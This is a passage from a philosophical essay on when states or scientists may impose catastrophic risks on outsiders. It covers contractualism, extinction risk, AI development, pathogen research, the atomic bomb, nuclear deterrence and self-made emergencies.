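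Hansson develops this thought in his own account of acceptable risk. He holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A pedestrian tolerates the danger from other people's cars because she drives too, or because a van brings her groceries. Steigleder objects that some pedestrians never drive, and that it is hard to tell whether all the risks people impose on one another balance out. But the risks need not balance exactly for everyone to be better off, and Steigleder himself allows unequal risks, provided that even the people who bear the most risk are better protected than they would otherwise be and have a chance to leave that position, and that the community supports those who are injured.

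The factory fails this test, because the villagers get nothing in return. The test also makes it hard to defend a state that endangers the whole world to protect itself. The state has to show that each person abroad is better off under the arrangement, not just that it saves more lives than it can be expected to take.

### Judging beforehand or afterwards

Contractualists also try to avoid adding up different people's complaints. They hold that an act is permissible if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. T. M. Scanlon, the best-known contractualist, compares individuals' complaints one at a time. In his example, Jones is trapped under live television cables, in severe pain but in no danger of permanent injury. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for twenty minutes, while waiting would leave him in pain for an hour. Scanlon thinks the rescuers must act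 immediately, however many millions are watching, because no single viewer would lose as much as Jones.

Yet Scanlon would let a company build new transmission towers to improve the picture, although some workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried argues that the difference depends on when people make their complaints. Judging a policy *ex ante* means considering each person's prospects beforehand, while judging it *ex post* means considering what finally happens to each person, as if she could foresee it.

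Fried thinks contractualism either forbids nearly everything or becomes the view it was meant to replace, which adds up harms and benefits across people. If people judge a policy ex post, whoever will die under it has a powerful reason to reject it. Almost every useful practice kills somebody eventually, so almost everything becomes impermissible, a result John Broome called "moral gridlock". If people judge ex ante, and they all face similar dangers and share similar benefits, each will prefer the policy that gives her the best chance. That will usually be the policy with the fewest expected deaths, which is also the one we would choose by adding up harms and benefits.

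Many contractualists respond by judging harms ex post when they are certain and ex ante when they are uncertain. Fried replies that the same act can fit both descriptions. If a vaccine kills one person in a million and doctors give it to ten million people, each patient runs a tiny risk, but about ten of them will die. In *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2012), she argues more broadly that critics of cost-benefit reasoning have mostly explained who should pay after an accident and have not offered a workable rule for deciding which useful but dangerous activities to allow.

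Fried is right about risks that people share more or less equally. She accepts that aggregation and ex ante contractualism can differ when people share risks unequally, though she thinks this seldom matters in practice for bodily harm. The difference matters a great deal when a state endangers outsiders to protect itself.

Adding up expected harms and benefits supports the government that releases a virus to save one city from an epidemic. A woman in another country gains nothing from the release and bears a one-in-100,000 chance that the virus kills everyone. She would reject the policy if the test were whether it improves her own prospects, and Hansson's account supports her. But a contractualist who compares individual complaints would probably side with the city, because holding back lowers a resident's chance of survival by about six percentage points, while releasing the virus lowers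 the woman's by only a thousandth of a point. So ex ante contractualism does not simply reduce to adding up, but this version does little to protect outsiders.

### When everyone's risk comes true together

With about 8.3 billion people alive, an act that has a 1% chance of killing everyone causes 83 million expected deaths. It also gives each person a 1% chance of dying.

A lottery that killed one person in every hundred would also give each person a 1% chance of dying. But it would be certain to kill 83 million people and leave more than eight billion alive, whereas the other act would most probably kill nobody but has a 1% chance of killing everyone.

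The gamble will probably kill no one, and that can reasonably count in its favour. But ordinary risks are tolerable partly because they don't harm everyone at once. When some people die on the roads, the survivors can support the bereaved families, punish careless drivers and rebuild a dangerous junction. After extinction, nobody would be left to do this. Steigleder permits risky social practices on the condition that the community acts as a kind of insurer, which it could not do if everyone were dead. He therefore treats a risk to a great many people as a W-risk even if it appears controllable. He would rather tolerate too much precaution against catastrophic risks than too little, unless the precautions could themselves cause a catastrophe.

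The two cases also differ because the lottery's survivors can have children, whereas extinction prevents all future lives. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, shows how much counting future people can change the calculation. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but the figure rises to ten billion if one uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ possible future people. Häggström hesitates to rely on either figure alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd demands.

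Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, note that many people do not regard the absence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. They argue that a government that did would have to impose extreme sacrifices on people now for minuscule reductions in risk. They think the interests of living people are enough to justify much more precaution. Using published estimates, they calculate that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The estimates are partly guesswork, but the comparison does not rely on the interests of future people.

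Nobody can ask future people for consent. If a catastrophe kills everyone, future people will never exist, and it is hard to say who has been wronged. But if it leaves a few survivors in a ruined world, their descendants will exist and may well have a complaint. So the difficulty of saying whom extinction would wrong is a poor reason to ignore future people altogether.

A risk that seems tolerable once may be intolerable if taken repeatedly. If humanity takes a 1% risk of extinction 69 times, and the risks are independent, it is slightly more likely to die out than to survive. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, because AI might save people from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new AI system separately. At 2% each, the chance of survival falls below half after 35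 systems.

### The taxi driver and the bridge

Häggström asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a canal bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would say no.

Häggström compares the taxi driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the AI model GPT-5. He notes that nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe, and that far more than four lives are at stake, though the model may also do far more good than saving five minutes. He adds that the driver, unlike Altman, asks his passengers. Häggström thinks these differences give Altman an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver has, and he concludes that the leading AI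 companies are acting impermissibly.

The case shows well that a 1% chance of death is not small, and that a driver should not take that chance on his passengers' behalf. But the larger stakes may not all favour restraint, since larger benefits count against it. Waiting for the bridge is also merely annoying, whereas someone who pleads necessity would most want the case to include his claim that waiting is dangerous.

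Suppose instead that one passenger is having a heart attack and has a 10% chance of dying if the taxi waits, but will recover if it gets across. Waiting then causes 0.1 expected deaths, and jumping causes 0.04. If all the passengers agree, the driver might reasonably jump. If the two healthy passengers refuse, it is much less clear that he may risk their lives, even though the expected deaths are the same. He has even less right to endanger the crew of the ship, who gain nothing if the taxi gets across.

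### Research on dangerous pathogens

Some virologists impose a risk of this kind when they alter viruses to spread more easily. They hope to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic and how to prepare for one, but an infected laboratory worker could start the kind of pandemic the research is meant to prevent. Scientists have tried to measure this risk.

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of work on virulent, transmissible influenza in one laboratory would carry an expected toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths. They multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection spreads worldwide and by the number of people such a pandemic might kill.

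Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had made a bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets, replied that their figures came from laboratories in general and did not account for the extra precautions in laboratories like his, such as vaccinating the staff. He put the risk far lower.

Specific precautions should count, but multiplying their failure rates can make a danger look much smaller than it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing. Multiplying gives a one-in-a-billion chance that all three fail, but the real chance is higher because a single fire could destroy them all. Hansson observes that the chance of the experts being wrong may be a large part of the risk for everyone else. If there is a 1% chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is right, the expected toll is at least 20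 to 14,000 deaths per laboratory-year.

The research may still be justified, because preventing one pandemic might save millions of people. But its defenders have to show that it is likely to prevent one, and that researchers would learn much less from safer experiments.

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research." It ended federal funding for this research in countries such as China and Iran. It also required officials to suspend other federally funded work of this kind until they had a new oversight policy, due within 120 days. The order left privately funded research to a later strategy. A government's rules can reduce the danger from the laboratories it funds, but a pandemic that begins in one country can kill people everywhere, and most of them have no say in that country's rules.

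### Whose consent would be enough

*Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, points out that requiring actual consent gives every member of society a veto over the actions that endanger them. A single objector could stop a railway. Some have proposed weaker forms of consent, but Häggström notes Hansson's reply that it is misleading to call an arrangement informed consent if individuals cannot opt out.

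Even real consent does not always justify imposing a risk. Steigleder contrasts a patient who accepts a dangerous operation to avoid death with a worker who accepts exposure to dangerous chemicals to avoid unemployment. The surgeon may rely on the patient's choice, but the employer may not rely on the worker's if she could easily make the factory safer, because she would be exploiting his situation. Similarly, a state that has made it dangerous for its neighbours to refuse a risk cannot treat their acceptance as free.

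People may also withdraw their consent, at least in some cases. In two examples that Fried discusses, Kamm thinks a town may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed, since the policy improves each person's chances. But she thinks it would be wrong for the town to agree in advance that a driver will not brake for a pedestrian whenever braking would kill five patients inside, because once the pedestrian is in the road, the risk is no longer in their interest. Fried thinks this gives too much weight to when we ask whether the risk is in someone's interest. Still, a person who agrees to a 1% risk has not obviously agreed to continue if it rises to 10%, and some dangerous projects cannot be stopped once they have begun.

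Hypothetical consent works best when someone cannot answer and the risk is for her own benefit. Surgeons operate on an unconscious patient because she would almost certainly agree. But a government that says foreigners would accept a danger if they were reasonable could ask them. If they refuse, the claim that they *would* agree does very little to justify the danger. A government cannot ask future people, so it has to consider what they would have reason to accept. They would have reason to accept a risk that makes their survival more likely, but hardly one that merely makes an earlier generation richer or keeps it independent.

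Majority consent is more useful for risks confined to one country. Voters can set a speed limit for everyone, including those who wanted a lower one, because they all use the roads and can change the limit later. They cannot reverse an extinction, and a national vote on risking one would leave out nearly everyone in danger. Even if every American agreed, they would make up only about 4% of humanity.

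Häggström objects to companies developing AI without democratic consent, though he does not think each person needs a veto. He wants elections in which the dangers of AI are a central issue and voters understand them. That would be much better than letting the companies decide, but people in other countries would still have no say.

An agreement among governments would cover far more people. Governments already accept some risks on their citizens' behalf, for instance by letting foreign airliners fly over their cities. But those citizens also travel and trade by air, and they can usually claim compensation if an aircraft crashes. A government's authority to protect its people seems much less likely to extend to letting another state risk all their lives. A dictator whose people never chose him has an even weaker claim to that authority.

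These substitutes for consent matter most when refusing is also dangerous. If an asteroid may destroy the Earth, anyone who vetoes an attempt to deflect it exposes everyone else to the impact, so nobody can reasonably demand a veto. People can still demand to see the evidence and to have a say through governments that answer to them. If most of them support the attempt after a fair and open debate, the scientists planning it have a much better claim to go ahead than if they had relied on their own judgement alone. Those who voted against it would still face a danger they had not accepted, but they would also have been in danger if the attempt had been rejected.

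## The atomic bomb and nuclear deterrence

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb worked in secret, so almost none of the people they endangered could debate the danger or vote on it. Many of the scientists believed they had no choice because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. States that keep nuclear weapons today similarly argue that their rivals leave them no choice, and no other argument that necessity justifies a catastrophic risk has lasted as long.

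### The race against Germany

German scientists split the uranium atom in 1938. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014), a history of the American teams that investigated the German programme, many people thought Germany might be two years ahead. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, the physicist who directed the Chicago laboratory of the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, warned that the Germans might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the Americans would have any. He had no intelligence reports and assumed that German physicists knew what he knew.

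His assumption was reasonable and partly true. But at about that time the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could afford, and they continued only with modest research on reactors. The Allies learned this gradually:

- **End of 1943:** British intelligence concluded that the German programme was going nowhere.
- **January 1944:** General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely, but would not treat this as final while some reports still pointed the other way.
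- **June 1944:** Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the United States *had been* in a serious race. In February he had said that it probably still was.
- **November 1944:** Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the Alsos teams, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time.
- **Spring 1945:** The Americans found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore near Stassfurt, and Groves wrote that its capture seemed to remove any possibility of a German bomb.

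After the war, as Time reported, Goudsmit told a Senate hearing that leading German physicists had thought such weapons were a century away.

Groves would not stop worrying about a German bomb until he had proof that the Germans were not building one. He had good reason for caution, since a mistake could have left Hitler as the only ruler with atomic weapons. But it is very hard to prove that a secret programme does not exist, so by this standard the emergency could last until Germany surrendered. International lawyers instead put the burden of proof on the state that pleads necessity.

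### Why Rotblat left and the others stayed

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the project with the British team. Miller (2005) quotes him explaining that he wanted the bomb only so the Allies could threaten to retaliate if Germany used one. He later recognised this as the argument for nuclear deterrence.

The Nuclear Museum's *Rotblat Account* reprints part of Joseph Rotblat's 1985 article about leaving the Manhattan Project. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were losing thousands of soldiers a day fighting Germany. Rotblat was shocked but stayed. In remarks quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, a study of his life, he says he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas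 Eve.

The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. Rotblat gave several explanations for why his colleagues stayed:

- Most often, they were curious to find out whether their calculations were right, and wanted to put off any debate until after the test.
- Some thought that the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly.
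- Others agreed that the project should stop, but feared that speaking up would damage their careers.
- The majority, in his view, had no moral scruples and left it to others to decide how to use their work.

This is one man's recollection after forty years, and he may have been too hard on people who disagreed with him. The argument about Japan was serious, but it was new, because Japan was not about to use an atomic bomb on anyone. The original fear of Germany therefore could not support it. The argument needed evidence that the war would otherwise last much longer and that nothing less terrible would end it.

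The project continued after the necessity that had justified starting it had ended. By then it had laboratories, factories and thousands of staff, and its leaders were finding other uses for it. In March 1945, 612 American bombers destroyed a plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin. Groves had requested the raid because the plant lay in the planned Soviet zone and American troops could not reach it before Soviet troops did.

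Rotblat's superiors also made it harder for others to reconsider. Security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets. Their chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so the official reason he gave was concern for his wife in Poland. Anyone who starts a dangerous project out of necessity should decide in advance what evidence would end it and let the people working on it see that evidence, so that they don't each have to work out alone whether the reason for being there still holds.

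### Whether the test could ignite the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. His colleague Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to travel across the country to discuss it with Compton. Air is mostly nitrogen, and Teller thought that if a bomb made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release more heat. If that heat spread faster than the air lost it, the reaction could travel through the whole atmosphere.

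Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, calculated that an atomic bomb was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Teller and two colleagues set out the reasoning in a 1946 report. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that the report compares how quickly fusion would heat the air with how quickly the air would cool by giving off X-rays. The fire could spread only if the heating were faster, and Teller and his colleagues found that the cooling always was. Where they lacked data, they chose assumptions that made the danger look larger. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

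Experiments in the 1950s showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse even less readily than the report had assumed. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that ignition was impossible and had never been a matter of probabilities. In a 1991 interview published in Horgan (2015), *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said he had been completely certain of this at the time of the test. But Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had measured the relevant reactions before the test, so scientists could not yet have ruled ignition out.

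Bethe was right about the atmosphere, but that does not settle whether it was right to go ahead, just as the pistol being empty did not clear the man who pulled the trigger in Steigleder's example. The physicists were in a far better position than he was, because they had checked and had strong theoretical reasons for confidence. The remaining risk was mostly that they had overlooked something, and the probability of that is hard to calculate.

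Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces the famous figure for the risk to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth were more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Bethe said she had completely misunderstood Compton. Horgan's article gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* repeats Buck's account, but her account is poor evidence of what anyone calculated in the 1940s.

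The threshold of three in a million is more useful as an example of a rule someone might adopt. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths, before counting future generations. That is far fewer than a Nazi victory might have caused. But Buck also quotes Compton as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis "than to run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind". Taken literally, this rules out any chance of extinction, so it is inconsistent with the threshold.

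The comparison with Nazi slavery also no longer applied by the time the Americans tested the bomb on 16 July 1945. Germany had surrendered more than two months earlier, so whatever risk of catastrophe the physicists thought they were taking, they were no longer taking it to stop Hitler.

### An emergency without end

Once the Soviet Union had its own bomb in 1949, it and the United States each threatened to destroy the other's cities if attacked. Walzer concluded in *Just and Unjust Wars* that supreme emergency had become a permanent condition. He thought that threatening to murder millions of civilians was wrong, but that in a world of suspicious states there might be no other practical way to prevent a nuclear attack.

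Treating the nuclear threat as a supreme emergency is hard to reconcile with Walzer's own test, which requires the danger to be imminent. Britain's supreme emergency lasted about two years on his account, but the nuclear one has lasted more than seventy. For most of that time, no government was about to launch an attack. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice required distant perils to be certain and inevitable, and a possible future attack is neither.

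A defender of deterrence can reply that missiles take only about half an hour to arrive, and nobody can build an arsenal in that time. If states had to wait to arm until an attack was imminent, they could never deter one. This reply explains why a state might have to prepare early, but not why it should be free to prepare indefinitely on the same grounds.

Imminence matters partly because someone in immediate danger has no time to find another way out. Ministers in 1940 could say that they had to use the bombers they already had. A government that has had decades to negotiate, reduce its arsenal or make accidental launches less likely cannot say the same. So the condition that there is no alternative should become stricter when an emergency becomes permanent. Walzer recognized part of this when he wrote that supreme emergency is never a stable position, and that states must seize any opportunity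 to escape it, even at some risk.

### Kavka's paradoxes

A state that threatens retaliation hopes never to carry it out. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) asks whether it can be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do. He imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race.

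Kavka calls this a "special deterrent situation". It has four conditions, which the agent must reasonably and correctly believe to hold:

1. He probably has to intend to harm innocent people in retaliation if he is to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack.
2. This intention would very likely prevent the attack.
3. The attack and the retaliation would both do very great harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the attack, or less.
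4. If the attack happened anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka also assumes that when enough is at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected consequences. To make this easier to accept, he limits the principle to preventing disasters that involve serious injustice, and to acts that carry at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent. He concludes from these assumptions that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

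Most people believe that intending to do wrong is itself wrong, even if the act never happens. If a man plans to kill his neighbour and fails only because the neighbour has a heart attack first, he seems as bad as a murderer. Kavka accepts this but thinks deterrent intentions are different. The would-be murderer wants his neighbour dead, whereas a state may form the intention to retaliate only to prevent an attack. If the intention works, the state never has to act on it.

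Kavka's second paradox is that a rational and good person could not form the intention to retaliate, even if it were right to do so. She knows that she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. If she ignores them, she is not good, and if she accepts them but still plans to retaliate, she is not rational. A vengeful person could form the intention easily. Kavka also concluded that a good person might have to corrupt herself to protect others. A state can do something similar by training officers to launch on command without asking whether launching still serves a purpose.

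Kavka admits that such situations may be rare, because bluffing often works. The third condition also fails if retaliation could kill all of humanity, since it could then do far more harm than the attack. *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (Kavka, 1987) replaces this condition with the requirement that the probabilities and amounts of harm strongly favour having the intention. A large arsenal can meet this requirement, but only if the chance of using it is small enough, so Kavka's argument depends on an estimate of that chance.

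### Threatening the innocent

In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), the natural-law philosophers John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez reject Kavka's conclusion. They hold that nobody may intend to kill innocent people, even conditionally, and that Western deterrence included such an intention because it threatened Soviet cities. They also deny that a state can avoid this intention by bluffing. A president might secretly resolve never to retaliate, but submarine crews and planning staffs must still be ready to do so. They conclude that the West should give up its deterrent, even though they expect this could lead to Soviet domination.

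Their point about the crews is persuasive, since a state's policy consists partly of what it has trained thousands of people to do. It is harder to accept that even the best chance of preventing a nuclear war could not justify the intention. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan also opposes nuclear deterrence but thinks this argument against it fails. The philosopher David Lewis points out in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* that a deterrent intention can be wrong for independent reasons, such as being too risky. If so, critics of deterrence don't have to win the dispute about intentions.

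Steven Lee compares deterrence with taking hostages. Someone who straps a bomb to a stranger's child to control the stranger wrongs the child, even if the stranger obeys and the bomb never goes off. Likewise, a state that threatens a city uses the inhabitants to control their government. Walzer thought the two cases differ in an important way, because people under a nuclear threat go on living ordinary lives, while a hostage loses her freedom. But the child would still have a complaint even if the bomb were so light that she never noticed it. The central wrong in both cases therefore seems to be exposing someone to death in order to influence someone else. The comparison leaves open whether anything could outweigh that wrong.

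### Which policy is more dangerous

Kavka thought a state may put many innocent people at a smaller risk to protect others from a graver one. In the early 1980s he and Douglas Lackey disagreed about whether American deterrence did this. Lackey argued that if the United States gave up its nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union might be more likely to attack or blackmail it, but the expected number of deaths would fall because an all-out exchange could no longer happen. Kavka thought Lackey underestimated the danger of Soviet aggression and domination.

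Invented figures show how they could disagree. Suppose that keeping the weapons carries a 2% chance of a war that kills 500 million people, which is 10 million expected deaths. Disarming carries a 10% chance of a one-sided attack that kills 20 million, which is 2 million expected deaths. Disarming is five times as likely to lead to a disaster, but has the lower expected toll. If there is also a 30% chance that a disarmed country falls under a tyranny that kills 50 million people, the expected toll of disarming rises by 15 million to 17 million, and keeping the weapons has the lower expected toll.

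Nobody knows the real probabilities of domination or nuclear war. Kavka suggested that when two disasters are about equally bad and people can tell only which is more likely, they should choose the policy that makes disaster less likely. But if all-out nuclear war could end civilisation, it would be considerably worse than domination, because people can sometimes recover from a tyranny.

Historians and political scientists have tried to test one factual premise of the argument for keeping nuclear weapons, that deterrence prevents wars. The long peace between the United States and the Soviet Union is consistent with this, but it may have other explanations, such as exhaustion after 1945. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, 2015) found that pairs of nuclear-armed states are not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs, whereas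 earlier work had implied that they were some 2.7 million times less likely. Such a large disagreement over much the same history suggests that there are too few cases to settle the matter. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, so deterrence does not prevent every war, though neither side used them.

The other premise is that the weapons are unlikely to be used by mistake. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack after an exercise scenario got into them. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were coming, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Optimists point out that somebody caught the error each time. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas replies that people become overconfident when they credit good management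 for outcomes that partly depended on luck.

The absence of nuclear war since 1949 is only limited evidence that the annual risk is low. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the world would still have had about a 46% chance of avoiding one for the following seventy-seven years. At 5% a year, that chance would have been only 2%. The record is therefore good evidence against a constant annual risk of 5%, but very weak evidence against 1%, which would still make a war more likely than not within a lifetime.

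Because of these uncertainties, a government cannot claim to know that its weapons reduce the total danger, as the lesser-evil justification for deterrence requires. But the uncertainties also do not show that disarming would be safer.

### People outside the confrontation

Most countries have no nuclear weapons and no ally that promises to use them on their behalf. A nuclear war could still ruin their harvests, even thousands of miles from any target, because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight around the world. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that more than two billion people could die in a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion in one between the United States and Russia, mostly from starvation. Other modellers think much less smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, so the numbers are very uncertain, but few experts expect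 the harm to stop at the borders of the countries at war.

Self-defence cannot justify exposing this farmer to danger, because neither he nor his government has threatened anybody. He resembles the child on the front of the tank more than a hostage, since nobody is using him to control his government. But the shooter in the tank case saves her own life, while a state that retaliates after a nuclear attack may save nobody. Kavka's imagined nation concedes that it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, so if it did, it could not justify the farmer's death to him as the lesser evil.

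The state could say that the threat also protects the farmer, because a war between great powers would disrupt his life even without nuclear weapons. That may be true, but on Hansson's account of fair risks, the state would have to show that the arrangement leaves him better off, and the evidence about deterrence is too weak to show this for anyone. Many governments without nuclear weapons plainly do not believe it. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no state that possessed them joined in. A government's vote does not establish its citizens' consent, but the result makes it very hard to claim that outsiders would accept the risk if asked.

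In 1996 the International Court of Justice left open whether a state may use nuclear weapons to survive. Even if it may, it must still choose the least harmful effective means. That would justify at most the smallest and safest arsenal that could deter an attack. A government that keeps more for prestige or bargaining power cannot tell the farmer that it had no choice.

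## Self-made emergencies and the claim that others would do it anyway

A government that keeps only the smallest arsenal able to deter its rival may still have helped make that rival dangerous, by threatening it for years or by building such weapons first. Many who plead necessity helped cause the emergency, and critics argue that this prior fault weakens or defeats their plea.

### Permitting the firebreak and punishing the fire

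*Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (Robinson, 1985) also discusses a man who starts a forest fire and then burns a neighbour's field to stop it. In this version, the defective muffler on his camper starts the fire, which threatens a town, and the field belongs to a farmer. When Robinson wrote, Colorado allowed the lesser-evils defence only if the emergency developed "through no conduct of the actor", so the driver would lose it even if he could not have known about the muffler. New York, Illinois and a few other states denied the defence only if he was at fault.

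Robinson objects that "at fault" is unclear, because the driver may have been careless about the muffler without foreseeing that a spark could endanger a town. The rule also treats him like someone who started the fire on purpose, since both would be guilty of arson for burning the field.

His main objection is that removing the defence discourages people from saving the town. Once the forest is burning, everybody should want someone to burn the field, no matter who started the fire. If the driver had no defence, the farmer could lawfully stop him, and two men could burn the same field side by side, one lawfully and the other criminally.

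Robinson would therefore let the driver keep the defence, but hold him responsible for what he did earlier. His liability should depend on what he intended or foresaw about the later harm when he created the emergency. Suppose a man starts a forest fire so that he will have grounds to burn his enemy's farm as a firebreak. Burning the farm is justified because it saves the town, but lighting the forest fire makes him guilty of intentionally destroying the farm. If he didn't intend this but knew that someone might need a firebreak there, he is guilty of destroying the farm recklessly. If he neither foresaw this nor should have, he is liable only for any offence he committed in starting the fire. His liability is the same if firefighters burn the farm instead. If he lets the town burn, he may be liable for that too, which gives him a reason to help.

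Larry Alexander, the critic of moral thresholds, sees no theoretical problem in punishing someone for a harm he was right to cause, odd as that may seem. He argues in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense* (2012) that a person can be culpable at one moment and not at a later one. According to Christopher's *Exculpation as Inculpation* (2017), criminal law usually bars a defence that the accused contrived, while most theorists would allow the defence and punish the accused for contriving it.

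The theorists' view seems morally better, because a complete bar makes innocent people suffer for the claimant's fault. Suppose a government carelessly lets a deadly virus escape from a laboratory, and can make a vaccine in time only by seizing a foreign company's factory. It would be perverse to tell the government to let people die because the escape was its fault.

The government's fault still matters. If the driver could stop the fire by burning either his own field or the farmer's, he should burn his own, even if it is worth more. Likewise, a government that caused an emergency should accept a more expensive remedy if that would spare other people. This makes it harder for the government to show that it had no alternative.

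International law seems harsher, since Article 25 denies the plea of necessity to a state that contributed substantially to the emergency. But losing the plea mainly means that the state must answer for breaking its obligation. Where no court will reliably punish the earlier carelessness, denying the plea may be the only way to hold the state responsible.

Any such reckoning comes after the risky act, and a catastrophe might prevent it, so people should also raise prior fault beforehand. A government that misjudged the first danger is a poor judge of how much risk to take in escaping it, and may prefer a dramatic rescue to admitting its mistake.

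### When each side makes the other's emergency

The driver caused his emergency alone, but in an arms race each side helps to cause the other's. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz called this the security dilemma. A state that fears attack arms itself. Its neighbours cannot be sure the weapons are only for defence, so they arm too, and the first state has more to fear. This can happen even if nobody wants a war. The historian Herbert Butterfield added that each side knows its own intentions are peaceful, so it has trouble believing that the other is afraid.

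Suppose North and South have a hundred missiles each. North builds fifty more as insurance, and South builds fifty to keep up. Neither is any safer, and neutral countries now live with three hundred missiles instead of two hundred. South can truthfully say that it was responding to North, and North can say that it was responding to what South might have done. South's fifty new missiles will seem to prove North right.

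Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, described something similar in a 1967 speech. He said the United States had more nuclear warheads than it had planned or needed because it had armed against a Soviet build-up that it feared but could not be sure of. He added that the Soviet build-up that followed was partly a reaction to the American one.

On Robinson's analysis, South may be justified in answering North's new missiles, but each government is responsible for the foreseeable effects of its earlier actions. Perhaps neither was at fault in the first round, since each made an honest mistake about the other, but by the fifth round neither can claim it did not expect a response.

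Neither government can treat the other's arsenal as something beyond its influence. North could offer to stop building if South also stops, with inspectors checking both. If North never made that offer, it has not shown that it had to build. North's case is much stronger if South refused a fair, verifiable offer, and South is then more to blame for the next round of building.

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is much less severe when defending is easier than attacking and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fort on North's border keeps an army out without threatening South's cities. A missile meant for retaliation could also be used to strike first, and South cannot tell which North intends. A government that says it only wants to be safe does not need missiles if forts would be enough.

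### Arming the future

In an arms race, each side can at least blame the other. Rich countries that one day plead a climate emergency will have largely themselves to blame, because they produced most of the emissions behind it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner examines a plea of this kind in *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010). It concerns a plan to put sulphate particles into the stratosphere, where they would cool the earth by blocking some of the sun's radiation. The climate scientist and Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen had revived interest in such plans in 2006. The argument runs roughly as follows:

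1. Cutting emissions is by far the best policy, but governments have made very little progress with it.
2. If they go on failing, people may eventually have to choose between catastrophic climate change and engineering the climate.
3. Both are bad, but engineering the climate is less bad.
4. People will not be able to choose it unless scientists start serious research now.

Conclusion: scientists should start that research now.

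Plenty of evidence supported the first premise. Global carbon emissions rose by almost thirty percent between 1990 and 2005, and Crutzen called the hope of decisive action "a pious wish". Gardiner accepts that governments had failed and asks why. People who burn fuel get the benefit at once, while much of the harm falls on poorer countries and on people not yet born, who cannot hold them to account. This tempts the affluent to accept weak arguments that suit them, a failing he calls moral corruption.

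The premise about governments' failure is a forecast that the governments making it could prove wrong. They resemble a driver who will not repair his sparking muffler but asks the town to pay for research into firebreaks. The town might well pay, since it may need the firebreaks, but it would surely tell him to fix the muffler first.

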